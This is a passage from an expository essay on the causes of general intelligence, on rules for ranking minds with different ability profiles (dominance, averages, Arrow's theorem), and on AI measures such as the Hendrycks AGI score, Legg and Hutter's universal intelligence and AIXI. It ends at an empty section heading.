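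The result doesn't require every ability to help every other equally, and it held when about 5 percent of the influences were harmful. When the researchers had abilities help each other strongly within four groups and weakly between them, they got four broad factors with *g* above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy. If abilities helped each other only within their groups, *g* would disappear.

If mutualism is right, people who start with a better vocabulary should gain more in reasoning, and those who start with better reasoning should gain more vocabulary. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) found both effects in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom they tested twice, about eighteen months apart. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a model in which *g* drives both abilities,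 or one based on Cattell's idea that people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge.

Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same result in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Their simulations also showed that such data could have favoured the rival models if those had been true. A third study, *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children*, followed children from age 7 to 13, some of whom had a language disorder. It used a different reasoning task and found effects between 0.13 and 0.28 in both directions.

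Three positive results at different ages are better evidence than most theories of *g* have. But nobody in these studies changed a child's vocabulary to see whether her reasoning changed. Good teaching could raise a child's vocabulary first and her reasoning later without either helping the other. The studies also cover only two abilities, while the theory has to explain correlations among dozens.

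### Shared processes that limit many tests

Kovacs and Conway use a number-series item to show that a test of numbers also tests the ability to hold back an obvious answer. Test-takers must choose which number continues the series 2, 4, 8 from 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16 at once, because each number doubles the last. Since 16 isn't available, they have to suppress it and look for another rule. The differences between the numbers could be 2, 4 and 6, which gives 14.

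Psychologists use the term executive processes for abilities such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and updating what is held in memory. According to process overlap theory, scores on verbal, spatial and numerical tests correlate because many of the tests use the same executive processes, along with skills specific to their content. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that no single process is necessary for every item on every test, so the theory does not include a general ability.

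Thomson's elements simply add up, whereas in process overlap theory a person has to clear several separate hurdles. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \prod_{l=1}^{D}\frac{e^{z_l}}{1+e^{z_l}}, \qquad z_l=\sum_{m=1}^{C} a_l(\theta_{lm}-b_l)$$

An item involves *D* domains, such as executive, verbal and spatial, and each domain has *C* processes. The person's level on process *m* in domain *l* is $\theta_{lm}$, the item's difficulty in that domain is $b_l$, and $a_l$ is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker people there. Levels add up within a domain, so strength in one process can make up for weakness in another. The chances of success in each domain are then multiplied together, so even excellent verbal skills can't make up for losing track of the question.

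Because these probabilities multiply, executive processes act as a bottleneck. If two people have 0.9 and 0.6 chances of meeting an item's verbal demands, and both have a 0.95 chance of meeting its executive demands, their chances of answering correctly are about 0.86 and 0.57. If both have only a 0.3 chance of meeting the executive demands, their chances of answering correctly fall to 0.27 and 0.18. The difference in verbal skill matters much less in the second case because both people usually fail to meet the executive demands. This would explain Spearman's law of diminishing returns, since more people in a low-scoring group would fail for executive reasons whatever the content of the test.

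Some experimental evidence supports a role for executive processes in reasoning. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023), people did worse on difficult matrix problems when a second task occupied their executive processes, but not when it occupied only their verbal or visual storage. Because this evidence comes from one kind of reasoning test, it can't show that executive processes explain correlations across a whole battery.

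Deary, Cox and Ritchie doubt that Kovacs and Conway's theory explains *g* at all. Tests of executive processes closely resemble the tests that produce *g*, and the two sets of scores nearly coincide, so "executive processes" may be just a new name for *g*. They also note that a bottleneck is compatible with a single general mechanism, just as one damaged player makes every cassette sound bad. To answer them, Kovacs and Conway would need to specify which executive processes each test uses and measure those processes separately.

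### When one ability changes

If *g* were a single cause that training could raise, scores should improve on every test that depends on it. Working memory was a promising target for training because it correlates strongly with reasoning. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme combined 145 comparisons in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"* (2016). People who practised got better at other working-memory tasks. But comparisons with control groups that also did some kind of training showed no convincing evidence of improvement in reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension or arithmetic.

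This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that working-memory capacity is the single cause and that these programmes increase it. It is less serious for Jensen, because nothing suggests that practice with memory tasks makes the brain faster. How serious it is for process overlap theory depends largely on whether the programmes improved executive processes or only taught tricks for particular tasks.

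The model's equations don't fully support Kovacs and Conway's view that the rarity of transfer makes mutualism implausible. In the sixteen-ability simulation, raising the limit of one ability enough to improve it by half a standard deviation would improve each of the others by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Detecting that would take more than 2,000 people in each group, far more than training studies usually have. The model also implies that a gain would fade if practice raised the score without raising the underlying limit.

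Schooling is a longer intervention, and in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year raises IQ by about one to five points. But IQ can rise without *g* rising. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (2015), Ritchie, Bates and Deary examined whether education is linked to gains in *g* or in specific skills, using 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and more tests at about 70. The data best fitted a model in which education improved specific skills directly, rather than through *g*.

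Scores have also changed unevenly between generations. Kovacs and Conway cite gains of as much as 15 IQ points in a generation on matrix tests, but 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. Whatever caused the rise didn't raise all abilities equally. But it could have left in place a single cause of the differences between people born in the same year, just as better nutrition can make a whole generation taller without changing why some siblings are taller than others.

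### Brain scans and injuries

In *The Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory (P-FIT) of intelligence*, Jung and Haier (2007) reviewed 37 imaging studies and linked intelligence to a network of regions, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes. Kovacs and Conway describe later work in which seven different tasks, from mental arithmetic to spatial memory, activated overlapping frontal and parietal areas even within one person's brain. They also cite a comparison of brain injuries by Woolgar and colleagues (2010), in which damage to certain frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of 6.5 points of fluid IQ, while the same amount of damage elsewhere in the brain predicted a loss of one point.

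Either a single general mechanism in those regions or several executive processes located close together could explain this. Kovacs and Conway favour several executive processes, partly because damage to each region contributed independently to the loss. They add that different test batteries produce *g* factors with different brain correlates, even though the factors correlate almost perfectly with each other.

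They also argue that people can't be using one general ability for both spatial and verbal tasks, because injured patients can lose either ability and keep the other. These patients show that specific abilities exist, but they don't rule out a general ability that supports both. Similarly, a decathlete with a broken wrist can't throw a javelin but can still run, even though his heart supports both events.

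*Fractionating Human Intelligence*, by Hampshire, Highfield and colleagues (2012), used brain scans to investigate whether intelligence is one system or several. The researchers scanned 16 people doing twelve cognitive tests and found that the tests activated two main frontal and parietal networks to different degrees, one associated with short-term memory and the other with reasoning. They then analysed the scores of about 44,600 people who had taken the same tests online, and found components that matched the two networks, plus a verbal one. In simulations based on the scans, a general factor appeared because most tests used more than one network. The researchers concluded that intelligence consists of several systems, each with its own capacity.

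The journal had invited Haier (2014) to write a preview of the article, and he worried that its main conclusions rested on a misuse of statistics. One problem is that Hampshire and colleagues used a method that always produces uncorrelated components, so the lack of correlation was not a discovery. Hampshire and Owen (2014) denied any substantial flaws. In *Yes, but flaws remain*, Haier and colleagues repeated their doubts about the factor analysis and also criticised the sampling and the narrow range of ability, which would weaken *g*.

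Ashton, Lee and Visser reanalysed the correlations and found that a model with *g* at the top fitted better than one in which most tests draw on a mix of independent components. In their *Brief response to Ashton and colleagues* (2014), Hampshire and colleagues claimed that Ashton's group had conceded that scans give a relatively unambiguous measure of how far tests use the same networks. This measure is the strongest part of the Hampshire group's approach, because it doesn't rely on the scores it is meant to explain. But scans of 16 people can't show whether the capacities of those networks vary independently across the population.

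Discover's *How Intelligent is IQ?* questions how much it matters whether memory and reasoning are separate systems. If every test requires both, the sum of a person's memory and reasoning works as a *g* score either way.

### *g* in other animals

Mice don't go to school or read, so a general factor in mice can't come from education or culture. In *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice* (2003), Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including navigating through water and avoiding a shock. Performance on all the tasks correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 38 percent of the variance. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed this and later research in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). They found the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence but called for further tests of whether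 the factor reflected it.

Their caution was sensible, because a timid mouse may do badly at every task by exploring less, and a monkey that isn't hungry may not work for food. Such differences would produce a general factor without a general mental capacity. The correlations may also be weaker than the best-known studies suggest. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), Poirier and colleagues found an average of only 0.185 across 555 correlations from animal studies. Animal research makes a purely cultural explanation of *g* less likely, but all four mechanisms could operate in a mouse.

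### Gardner's and Sternberg's several intelligences

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have seven relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other features of nature. To identify them, he looked for abilities that brain damage can remove or spare separately, that appear in prodigies, and that have their own course of development. He didn't derive them from test correlations, because he thought ordinary tests measured mostly language and logic.

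Visser, Ashton and Vernon tested Gardner's theory in *Beyond g* (2006) by giving 200 adults two tests for each of its eight intelligences. Tests of language, logic, spatial ability, nature and understanding others all loaded substantially on a common *g*. Loadings were lower for music, self-knowledge and especially bodily skill. Gardner replied that the tests still relied too much on language and logic. He may be right about some of them, but it is up to him to provide better ones. The evidence so far suggests that his more academic intelligences are not independent. Musical and bodily talent seem more separate, though whether to call them intelligences is partly a choice of words.

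Robert Sternberg proposed three abilities in *Beyond IQ* (1985). School tests mostly measure analytical ability. People use creative ability to deal with novel problems and practical ability to get things done in everyday settings. Sternberg complained, fairly, that someone can do well on puzzles with one right answer and still not know how to handle a difficult boss. In the Rainbow Project (2006), he and his collaborators gave tests of all three abilities to about a thousand students. Adding these tests to school grades and the SAT, the American admissions test, improved the prediction of first-year university grades.

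That result supports wider testing, but a test can improve a prediction by measuring motivation or experience. In a 2003 reanalysis of Sternberg's test, Nathan Brody found that the three abilities correlated with one another and with conventional intelligence tests. In *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, published the same year, Linda Gottfredson argued that the evidence for a practical intelligence separate from *g* was thin and selective. Sternberg's three abilities are probably better seen as additions to *g* than as replacements for it.

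### A capacity or an index

Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a capacity that would explain it. Only the single-cause theory clearly includes psychological *g*. If that theory is right, each person's brain has something general to measure and perhaps to improve.

In mutualism, *g* is an index. Kovacs and Conway also treat it as one, and compare it to general health or socioeconomic status. Socioeconomic status summarises a person's income, education and occupation, but low status doesn't cause a low income, because income is part of what "low status" means. Thomson's theory is harder to classify because its *g* is a sum over the whole mind, which Burt could reasonably call a capacity.

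Process overlap theory is closer to a theory of general capacity than its proponents' comparison suggests. In the theory, no single process is necessary for every test item, but someone with excellent executive processes would still have an advantage on most tests. For many purposes, that person has a general ability, even if it consists of several parts that can fail separately.

An index can predict just as well as a capacity. The correlation between *g* and examination results is the same under all four theories, and so is an employer's reason for using a test. Whether *g* is an index or a capacity matters to anyone who wants to change it or apply it to new kinds of minds. A doctor can improve a patient's general health only through something specific, such as the heart, the lungs or diet. Likewise, if *g* is only an index, it can be raised only by improving the abilities or processes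 behind it.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour one theory. The weak biological correlates and uneven gains make a single strong cause look unlikely, but many small biological influences that affect the whole brain remain plausible. These could operate alongside shared executive processes and abilities that help each other grow. Kovacs and Conway accept that several sources may contribute to *g*, but Deary, Cox and Ritchie complain that Kovacs and Conway never say how much of *g* process overlap should explain.

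## Ranking minds that are better at different things

Even if psychologists agreed on what causes *g*, that would not settle who is more intelligent when two people are good at different things. Suppose a researcher has measured every ability that anyone considers relevant. Each mind then has a profile, a list with one score per ability. To say which mind is more intelligent, she still needs a rule for ranking the profiles.

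### Dominance

The least disputed rule is dominance, which ranks one mind above another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. It needs no weights and uses only the order of the scores on each test, so it works even if nobody knows how large the gaps between scores are.

One person dominates another by scoring at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one, but this is rare when many abilities are compared. If ten abilities are uncorrelated, one person dominates the other in only one pair out of 512. Positive correlations make dominance more common. If scores follow the bell curve and every two abilities correlate at 0.5, the share of pairs in which one person dominates is 2/(*n* + 1) for *n* abilities, which is two thirds for two abilities and two in eleven for ten. Testing more abilities makes dominance rarer, since a new test can break a case of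 dominance but can create one only between people who tied on everything else.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, examine words such as "healthy", "democratic" and "intelligent", which depend on several dimensions. They call ranking by dominance the Strong Pareto Rule, and they doubt that it matches how people use these words, because it leaves so many pairs unranked. For example, people say that one friend is healthier than another even when the healthier friend has worse knees.

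### Weights and averages

Suppose Nadia scores 9 in mathematics and 1 in language, and Omar scores 5 in both. Neither dominates. If mathematics has weight *w* and language has weight 1 − *w*, Nadia's weighted average is 1 + 8*w*, while Omar's is 5 whatever the weight. Nadia comes out ahead if *w* is above one half and Omar if it is below. At exactly one half they tie, but only if the researcher combines the scores with the ordinary arithmetic mean:

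| | Nadia (9, 1) | Omar (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic mean** | 5 | 5 |
| **Geometric mean** | 3 | 5 |
| **Minimum** | 1 | 5 |

The arithmetic mean is compensatory. With equal weights, each extra point in mathematics makes up for a missing point in language. The minimum is non-compensatory, since no score in mathematics would lift Nadia above 1. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two scores, lies in between. Nadia could match Omar on it, but only with a score of 25 in mathematics.

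The purpose of the ranking might make one of these averages correct, but nothing about Nadia and Omar themselves does. A research group that already has a good writer can ignore Nadia's weak language skills and would prefer her to Omar. A doctor who has to calculate a dose and then explain it to the patient is limited by whichever she does worse, so the minimum of the two scores is more relevant to her job.

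### Counting abilities as votes

One could try to avoid weights and averages by counting the abilities on which each person is ahead. Here are three people's scores:

| | Language | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amal** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bruno** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Clara** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Bruno beats Amal on arithmetic and memory, Clara beats Bruno on language and memory, and Amal beats Clara on language and arithmetic. If the person who wins on most abilities counts as more intelligent, then Bruno is more intelligent than Amal, Clara than Bruno, and Amal than Clara. This cycle is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who found it in elections. Ranking by the arithmetic mean avoids the cycle, because all three have a mean of 2.

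The linguist Galit Sassoon has suggested another kind of counting for "intelligent", in which the more intelligent person meets the required standard on more dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this can rank two people equally even when one is better on every dimension. If the standard is 50 on each of three tests, someone who scores 90 on all three ranks no higher than someone who scores 55 on all three.

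In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he was asking how to derive a collective ranking of options, such as policies or candidates, from the preferences of individuals. D'Ambrosio and Hedden put dimensions in the place of voters. For minds, the conditions on a ranking rule are then:

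- It uses only the order of the minds on each ability, ignoring the size of the gaps and making no comparisons between abilities.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking. Complete means that any two minds are comparable, and transitive means that if A is at least as intelligent as B, and B as C, then A is at least as intelligent as C.
- It works for every possible combination of profiles.
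- A mind that is ahead on every ability ranks higher.
- The ranking of two minds depends only on their own scores, not on a third mind's.
- No single ability settles every comparison in which two minds differ on it.

With two or more abilities and at least three minds, no rule meets all six.

The example of Amal, Bruno and Clara shows roughly why. Suppose that language and memory together are enough, so that anyone ahead on both ranks higher whatever their arithmetic. Clara is ahead of Bruno on both, so she ranks above him. If Amal also ranks above Bruno, his lead in language has outweighed Bruno's leads in arithmetic and memory. If he doesn't, then Clara, who is above Bruno, must also be above Amal, although she is ahead of him only on memory. Either way, one ability has outweighed the other two. The remaining conditions then imply that it does so in every other comparison as well. By a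 similar argument, any larger group of abilities that is enough contains a smaller group that is also enough, so starting with all the abilities and repeating the argument leaves only one.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden think it nearly impossible to deny that a mind ahead on every dimension ranks higher, and implausible for most such words that one dimension overrides the rest. Excluding strange profiles looks more promising, since few people combine brilliant verbal ability with hopeless spatial reasoning. But weaker versions of the requirement to rank every possible profile still lead to impossibility results, and the exclusion would suit machines badly, since even a pocket calculator has a profile that no human has. D'Ambrosio and Hedden would rather drop the requirement that the ranking be complete and transitive, or let the ranking rule use more than the order of the scores.

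### Using more than the order

Weighted sums meet the rest of Arrow's conditions if the gaps on each scale are meaningful and a gap on one ability can be compared with a gap on another. Without that comparison, the ranking depends on the units. If an examiner doubles all the mathematics scores, Nadia has 18 and 1 and Omar has 10 and 5, so their averages, which were tied, become 9.5 for Nadia and 7.5 for Omar.

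Weighted products, such as the geometric mean, don't have this problem. Doubling the mathematics scores multiplies both people's geometric means by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. But products require each scale to have a true zero. Someone with scores of 9 and 2 has a lower geometric mean than Omar (4.2 against 5). Adding 10 to every score makes hers slightly higher (15.1 against 15). Since IQ has no true zero, a geometric mean of IQ scores depends partly on where the test's designers chose to start the scale.

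The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a gap between AI scores isn't meaningful. Someone who answers six of ten mathematics questions isn't 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who answers four, and a rise from 40 to 50 percent on a benchmark may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 50 to 60.

The essay takes an example from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that a system has a 50% chance of completing. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to those minutes, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress combined. Counted in doublings, it was slightly more than one, compared with about eight to get from one minute to 293. The measurements don't determine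 which description shows the real size of the improvement.

According to the essay, the order of benchmark scores is still mostly meaningful, because the system with the higher score is probably better at whatever the benchmark tests. A stronger reply, also discussed in the essay, is that the gaps between scores can be meaningful too, as they are in chess ratings. A given difference in Elo rating implies the same odds of winning whoever the players are. Researchers can treat test questions as opponents, and if all the questions separate strong from weak candidates equally sharply, they get a scale with equal gaps. But these are equal gaps in the log-odds of answering correctly. Treating them as equal gaps in mathematical ability assumes that being good at mathematics is the same as being good at answering those questions.

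The objection seems right as a warning against reading growth rates off a graph, but it matters less for ranking minds, because a ranking rule can use gaps that someone has stipulated. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, defend a version of this answer for dimensions with different kinds of scale. Reaction time, for instance, is on a ratio scale, while essay grades from A to E may only be ordinal. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya combines conditions like Arrow's with a requirement that tiny changes in scores never cause sudden jumps in the ranking. Under these conditions, if nobody can compare dimensions across the different kinds of scale, one group of dimensions must settle the ranking, and the rest don't count even as tie-breakers.

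Hedden and Nebel trace this to how the theorem handles units. If every number in a list of lengths doubles, the objects may be twice as long, or somebody may have switched from inches to half-inches. The standard mathematics treats both cases the same way. A change of units shouldn't affect a ranking, but they see no general reason why a real change that produces the same numbers must also leave the ranking unchanged.

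A house-hunter who will pay £10 a month to shorten her commute by a minute can rank flats by rent and travel time, although there is no natural exchange rate between pounds and minutes. If the landlords list their rents in pence, her rate becomes 1,000 pence per minute and her ranking stays the same. Similarly, a researcher could stipulate that a certain improvement in reaction time counts as much as one essay grade. Hedden and Nebel show that rules of this kind are possible, but they don't claim that any particular one is correct.

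### Comparisons with no sharp answer

If many exchange rates are possible, some comparisons may have no definite answer. D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue that this is already true of "healthier". Suppose Bill has excellent joints and a mediocre heart. Now imagine a long series of possible Suzys. All of them have slightly worse joints than Bill, and each has a slightly better heart than the one before. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but there is no obvious step at which the answer changes.

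On their account, the context of a conversation rules out some ways of combining the dimensions and leaves others admissible. A comparison is determinately true if it is true on all the admissible ones. Suppose an employer would accept any weight for mathematics between 0.4 and 0.6. Nadia's weighted average then lies between 4.2 and 5.8, so it is indeterminate whether she beats Omar, who has 5. She determinately beats someone with 4 in both subjects, even though she doesn't dominate that person. If the employer would accept any positive weights, one person determinately beats another only by dominating them.

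One could instead conclude that neither Nadia nor Omar is at least as intelligent as the other, which makes intelligence a partial order. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are more sympathetic to the view that one of them is at least as intelligent as the other, but that it is indeterminate which. The difference between these views matters little to someone choosing between the two candidates, because on both views she has to narrow the weights herself. She would not have to if there were a principled source of weights that held in every context, such as the simplicity of the tasks.

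### The ten-ability AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, combine abilities into a single published number. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, tested AI systems on tasks like those in human test batteries, and gave each ability 10 percent of the total to favour breadth. Their scores for two OpenAI models, neither of them current, were:

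| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (percent)** | **27** | **57** |

On these figures, GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on some, so one can call it the more intelligent of the two on these abilities without choosing any weights. GPT-5's overall score of 57 percent does depend on the weights. It would be 100 percent if all the weight were on mathematics and zero if it were all on memory storage.

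Weighting abilities equally still involves a choice, because the total depends on which abilities are included and how they are divided. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the human model has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. If they had included those six and GPT-5 had scored zero on each, its total would have been about 36 percent. The list of sixteen also treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Merging those two rows of the table and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's total to 61 percent.

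*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an arithmetic mean lets excellent performance in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with no long-term memory storage could still reach 90 percent. A geometric mean would prevent that, but it would also hide all the progress between the two models, giving both zero because both score zero on memory storage. If GPT-5 gained a single point there, its geometric mean would rise from zero to 49 percent.

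These disagreements disappear at the top of the scale. Each ability can contribute at most 10 points, so superhuman mathematics can't make up for poor memory. A system reaches 100 percent only with full marks on all ten abilities, whether the scores are combined by arithmetic mean, geometric mean or minimum. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accordingly reads the definition as requiring a system to match an educated adult on every ability. Defining AGI therefore takes only a list of abilities and a standard for each, but any score below 100 percent also depends on the weights and the type of average.

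*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by some of the definition's co-authors, presents the definition as a precise starting point for debate, without claiming that everyone means the same thing by AGI. The profile is more useful for that debate than the total score because it shows that GPT-5's largest deficit was in storing new memories.

### Capability and generality

Two systems can also have the same average because one fails only hard tasks and the other fails tasks of every difficulty. In 2021 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed describing a system by two numbers, capability and generality. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, build on their approach. Researchers sort tasks by difficulty, *h*, and plot the share that the system solves at each level, *ψ*(*h*). The area under this curve measures capability. Generality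 depends on how widely the successes are spread:

$$S^2=\int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \text{generality}=\frac{1}{S}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average difficulty at which the system succeeds. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder, while another solves half the tasks at every level. They have equal capability, but the first system's spread is about 3.2 and the second's is about 6.5, so the first is twice as general. It is also easier to rely on, because its users know which tasks it will fail.

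Dhar and colleagues suggest dropping intelligence and evaluating systems by generality, but their formula isn't enough on its own. A system that solves only tasks of difficulty 5 to 10, and fails all the easier ones, gets the same generality score as the steady system. A system that can do nothing harder than 2 scores almost four times as high. Generality is therefore useful only alongside capability. But with two numbers per system, a capable but patchy system scores higher on one and a weaker but steadier system scores higher on the other, so ranking them raises the same problem as ranking Nadia and Omar.

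The method also requires everyone to agree on which tasks are difficult. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources needed to solve a task, but those resources depend on the solver. Most people recognise a friend's face at once and need pen and paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, while a calculator does the multiplication instantly and can't recognise anyone. The successes of either one therefore look scattered when tasks are sorted by how difficult they are for the other.

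## Formulas that define intelligence as a single quantity

An employer can choose weights to suit a job, but a ranking of all possible minds needs weights that favour no particular job, culture or species. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to derive such weights from the theory of computation. After surveying psychologists' definitions, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

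### Universal intelligence, term by term

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent has observed. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

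An agent $\pi$ has a score $V_\mu^\pi$ in each environment $\mu$, which is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total can't exceed 1. They then define universal intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, including random ones. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, but most long strings of random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one with 20.

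Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, or the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They note that IQ tests already rely on this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decision-making but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the formula assumes, without justification, that expecting simplicity is intelligent.

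Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have a very low score because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it would get some reward in many simple environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score. They suggest that a human may not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

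Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

### AIXI, a predictor joined to a planner

Hutter had earlier described an ideal agent called AIXI, which gets the highest possible universal intelligence. No computer could run it, but its design shows what the formula rewards. At each step, AIXI does three things:

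1. It considers every computable environment and gives each a probability, based on its simplicity and on how well it predicted the observations so far.
2. For every possible plan, it averages the rewards it would get across those environments, using the probabilities as weights.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

Suppose only two environments still fit the evidence, both equally well, and their shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI assigns a probability of 0.8 to the simpler environment and 0.2 to the more complex one. In the simpler environment, the left lever gives a reward of 0.6 and the right lever gives 0.2. In the more complex one, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 1. With one pull remaining, AIXI's expected reward is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the left lever and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 ×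 1 = 0.36 for the right, so it pulls the left.

AIXI predicts by working out the probabilities, using a method called Solomonoff induction, and controls by searching through the plans. If it kept its predictor but chose actions at random, its forecasts could still be excellent, but by this measure it would be no more intelligent than any other agent that acts at random. If it kept its planner but had a poor predictor, it would choose its plans using wrong forecasts. Either failure would lower its score, and the score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

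Universal intelligence therefore measures control, and prediction counts only as far as it helps the agent earn reward. AIXI's top score doesn't independently support the formula, because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an earlier measure that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations.

### When the reference machine changes

Here are two agents' scores in three environments, with the weighted sums under two sets of weights:

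| | Scores in the three environments | Weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| **Agent B** | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The environments' shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long in the first case, and 3, 2 and 1 bits long in the second. Lengthening one program by two bits and shortening another by two reverses the agents' ranking, although neither agent has changed.

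Program lengths can change in this way because they depend on the programming language, or what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A language with a built-in command for chess makes chess a simple environment. Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines changes the lengths by no more than the length of a translator. That change hardly matters for a program of a million bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

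Legg and Hutter admitted that a change of machine could reorder agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an AIXI built for one machine can score almost 0 on another, even though other agents score almost 1 there. They take the first action this AIXI would choose and construct a machine that gives nearly all the weight to a single environment, in which that action leads to no reward ever again and any other action leads to the maximum reward forever. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a machine on which its score is close to the highest possible.

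Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one choice and punishes the other. In an example from *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), nobody should want to ride in a car driven by universal AI, which would start with no knowledge of Earth, but Google's driving system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Ranking any two agents that perform differently therefore requires weighting the environments.

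Defenders can reply that Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived, since nobody would choose a language whose shortest programs penalize one particular agent. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, because such agents can cope with many kinds of environment. That seems plausible when one agent is much better than another almost everywhere, but less so when the two have different strengths, as A and B do.

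The reply also needs an account of which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to derive a stable set of weights for the machines from the lengths of the translators between them, but no such set exists. One could instead require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Some harmful machines would also come close to meeting this requirement. By Leike and Hutter's formula, a translator of about ten bits is enough to run ordinary programs on a machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy whenever the policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum.

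AIXI's predictor is much less sensitive to the choice of machine than AIXI itself. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), switching machines changes the limit on a universal predictor's errors only by a constant, while AIXI has no comparable guarantee. A predictor sees what happens next even when its prediction was wrong, but an agent that wrongly expects a bad result from an action may never try it.

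### No free lunch

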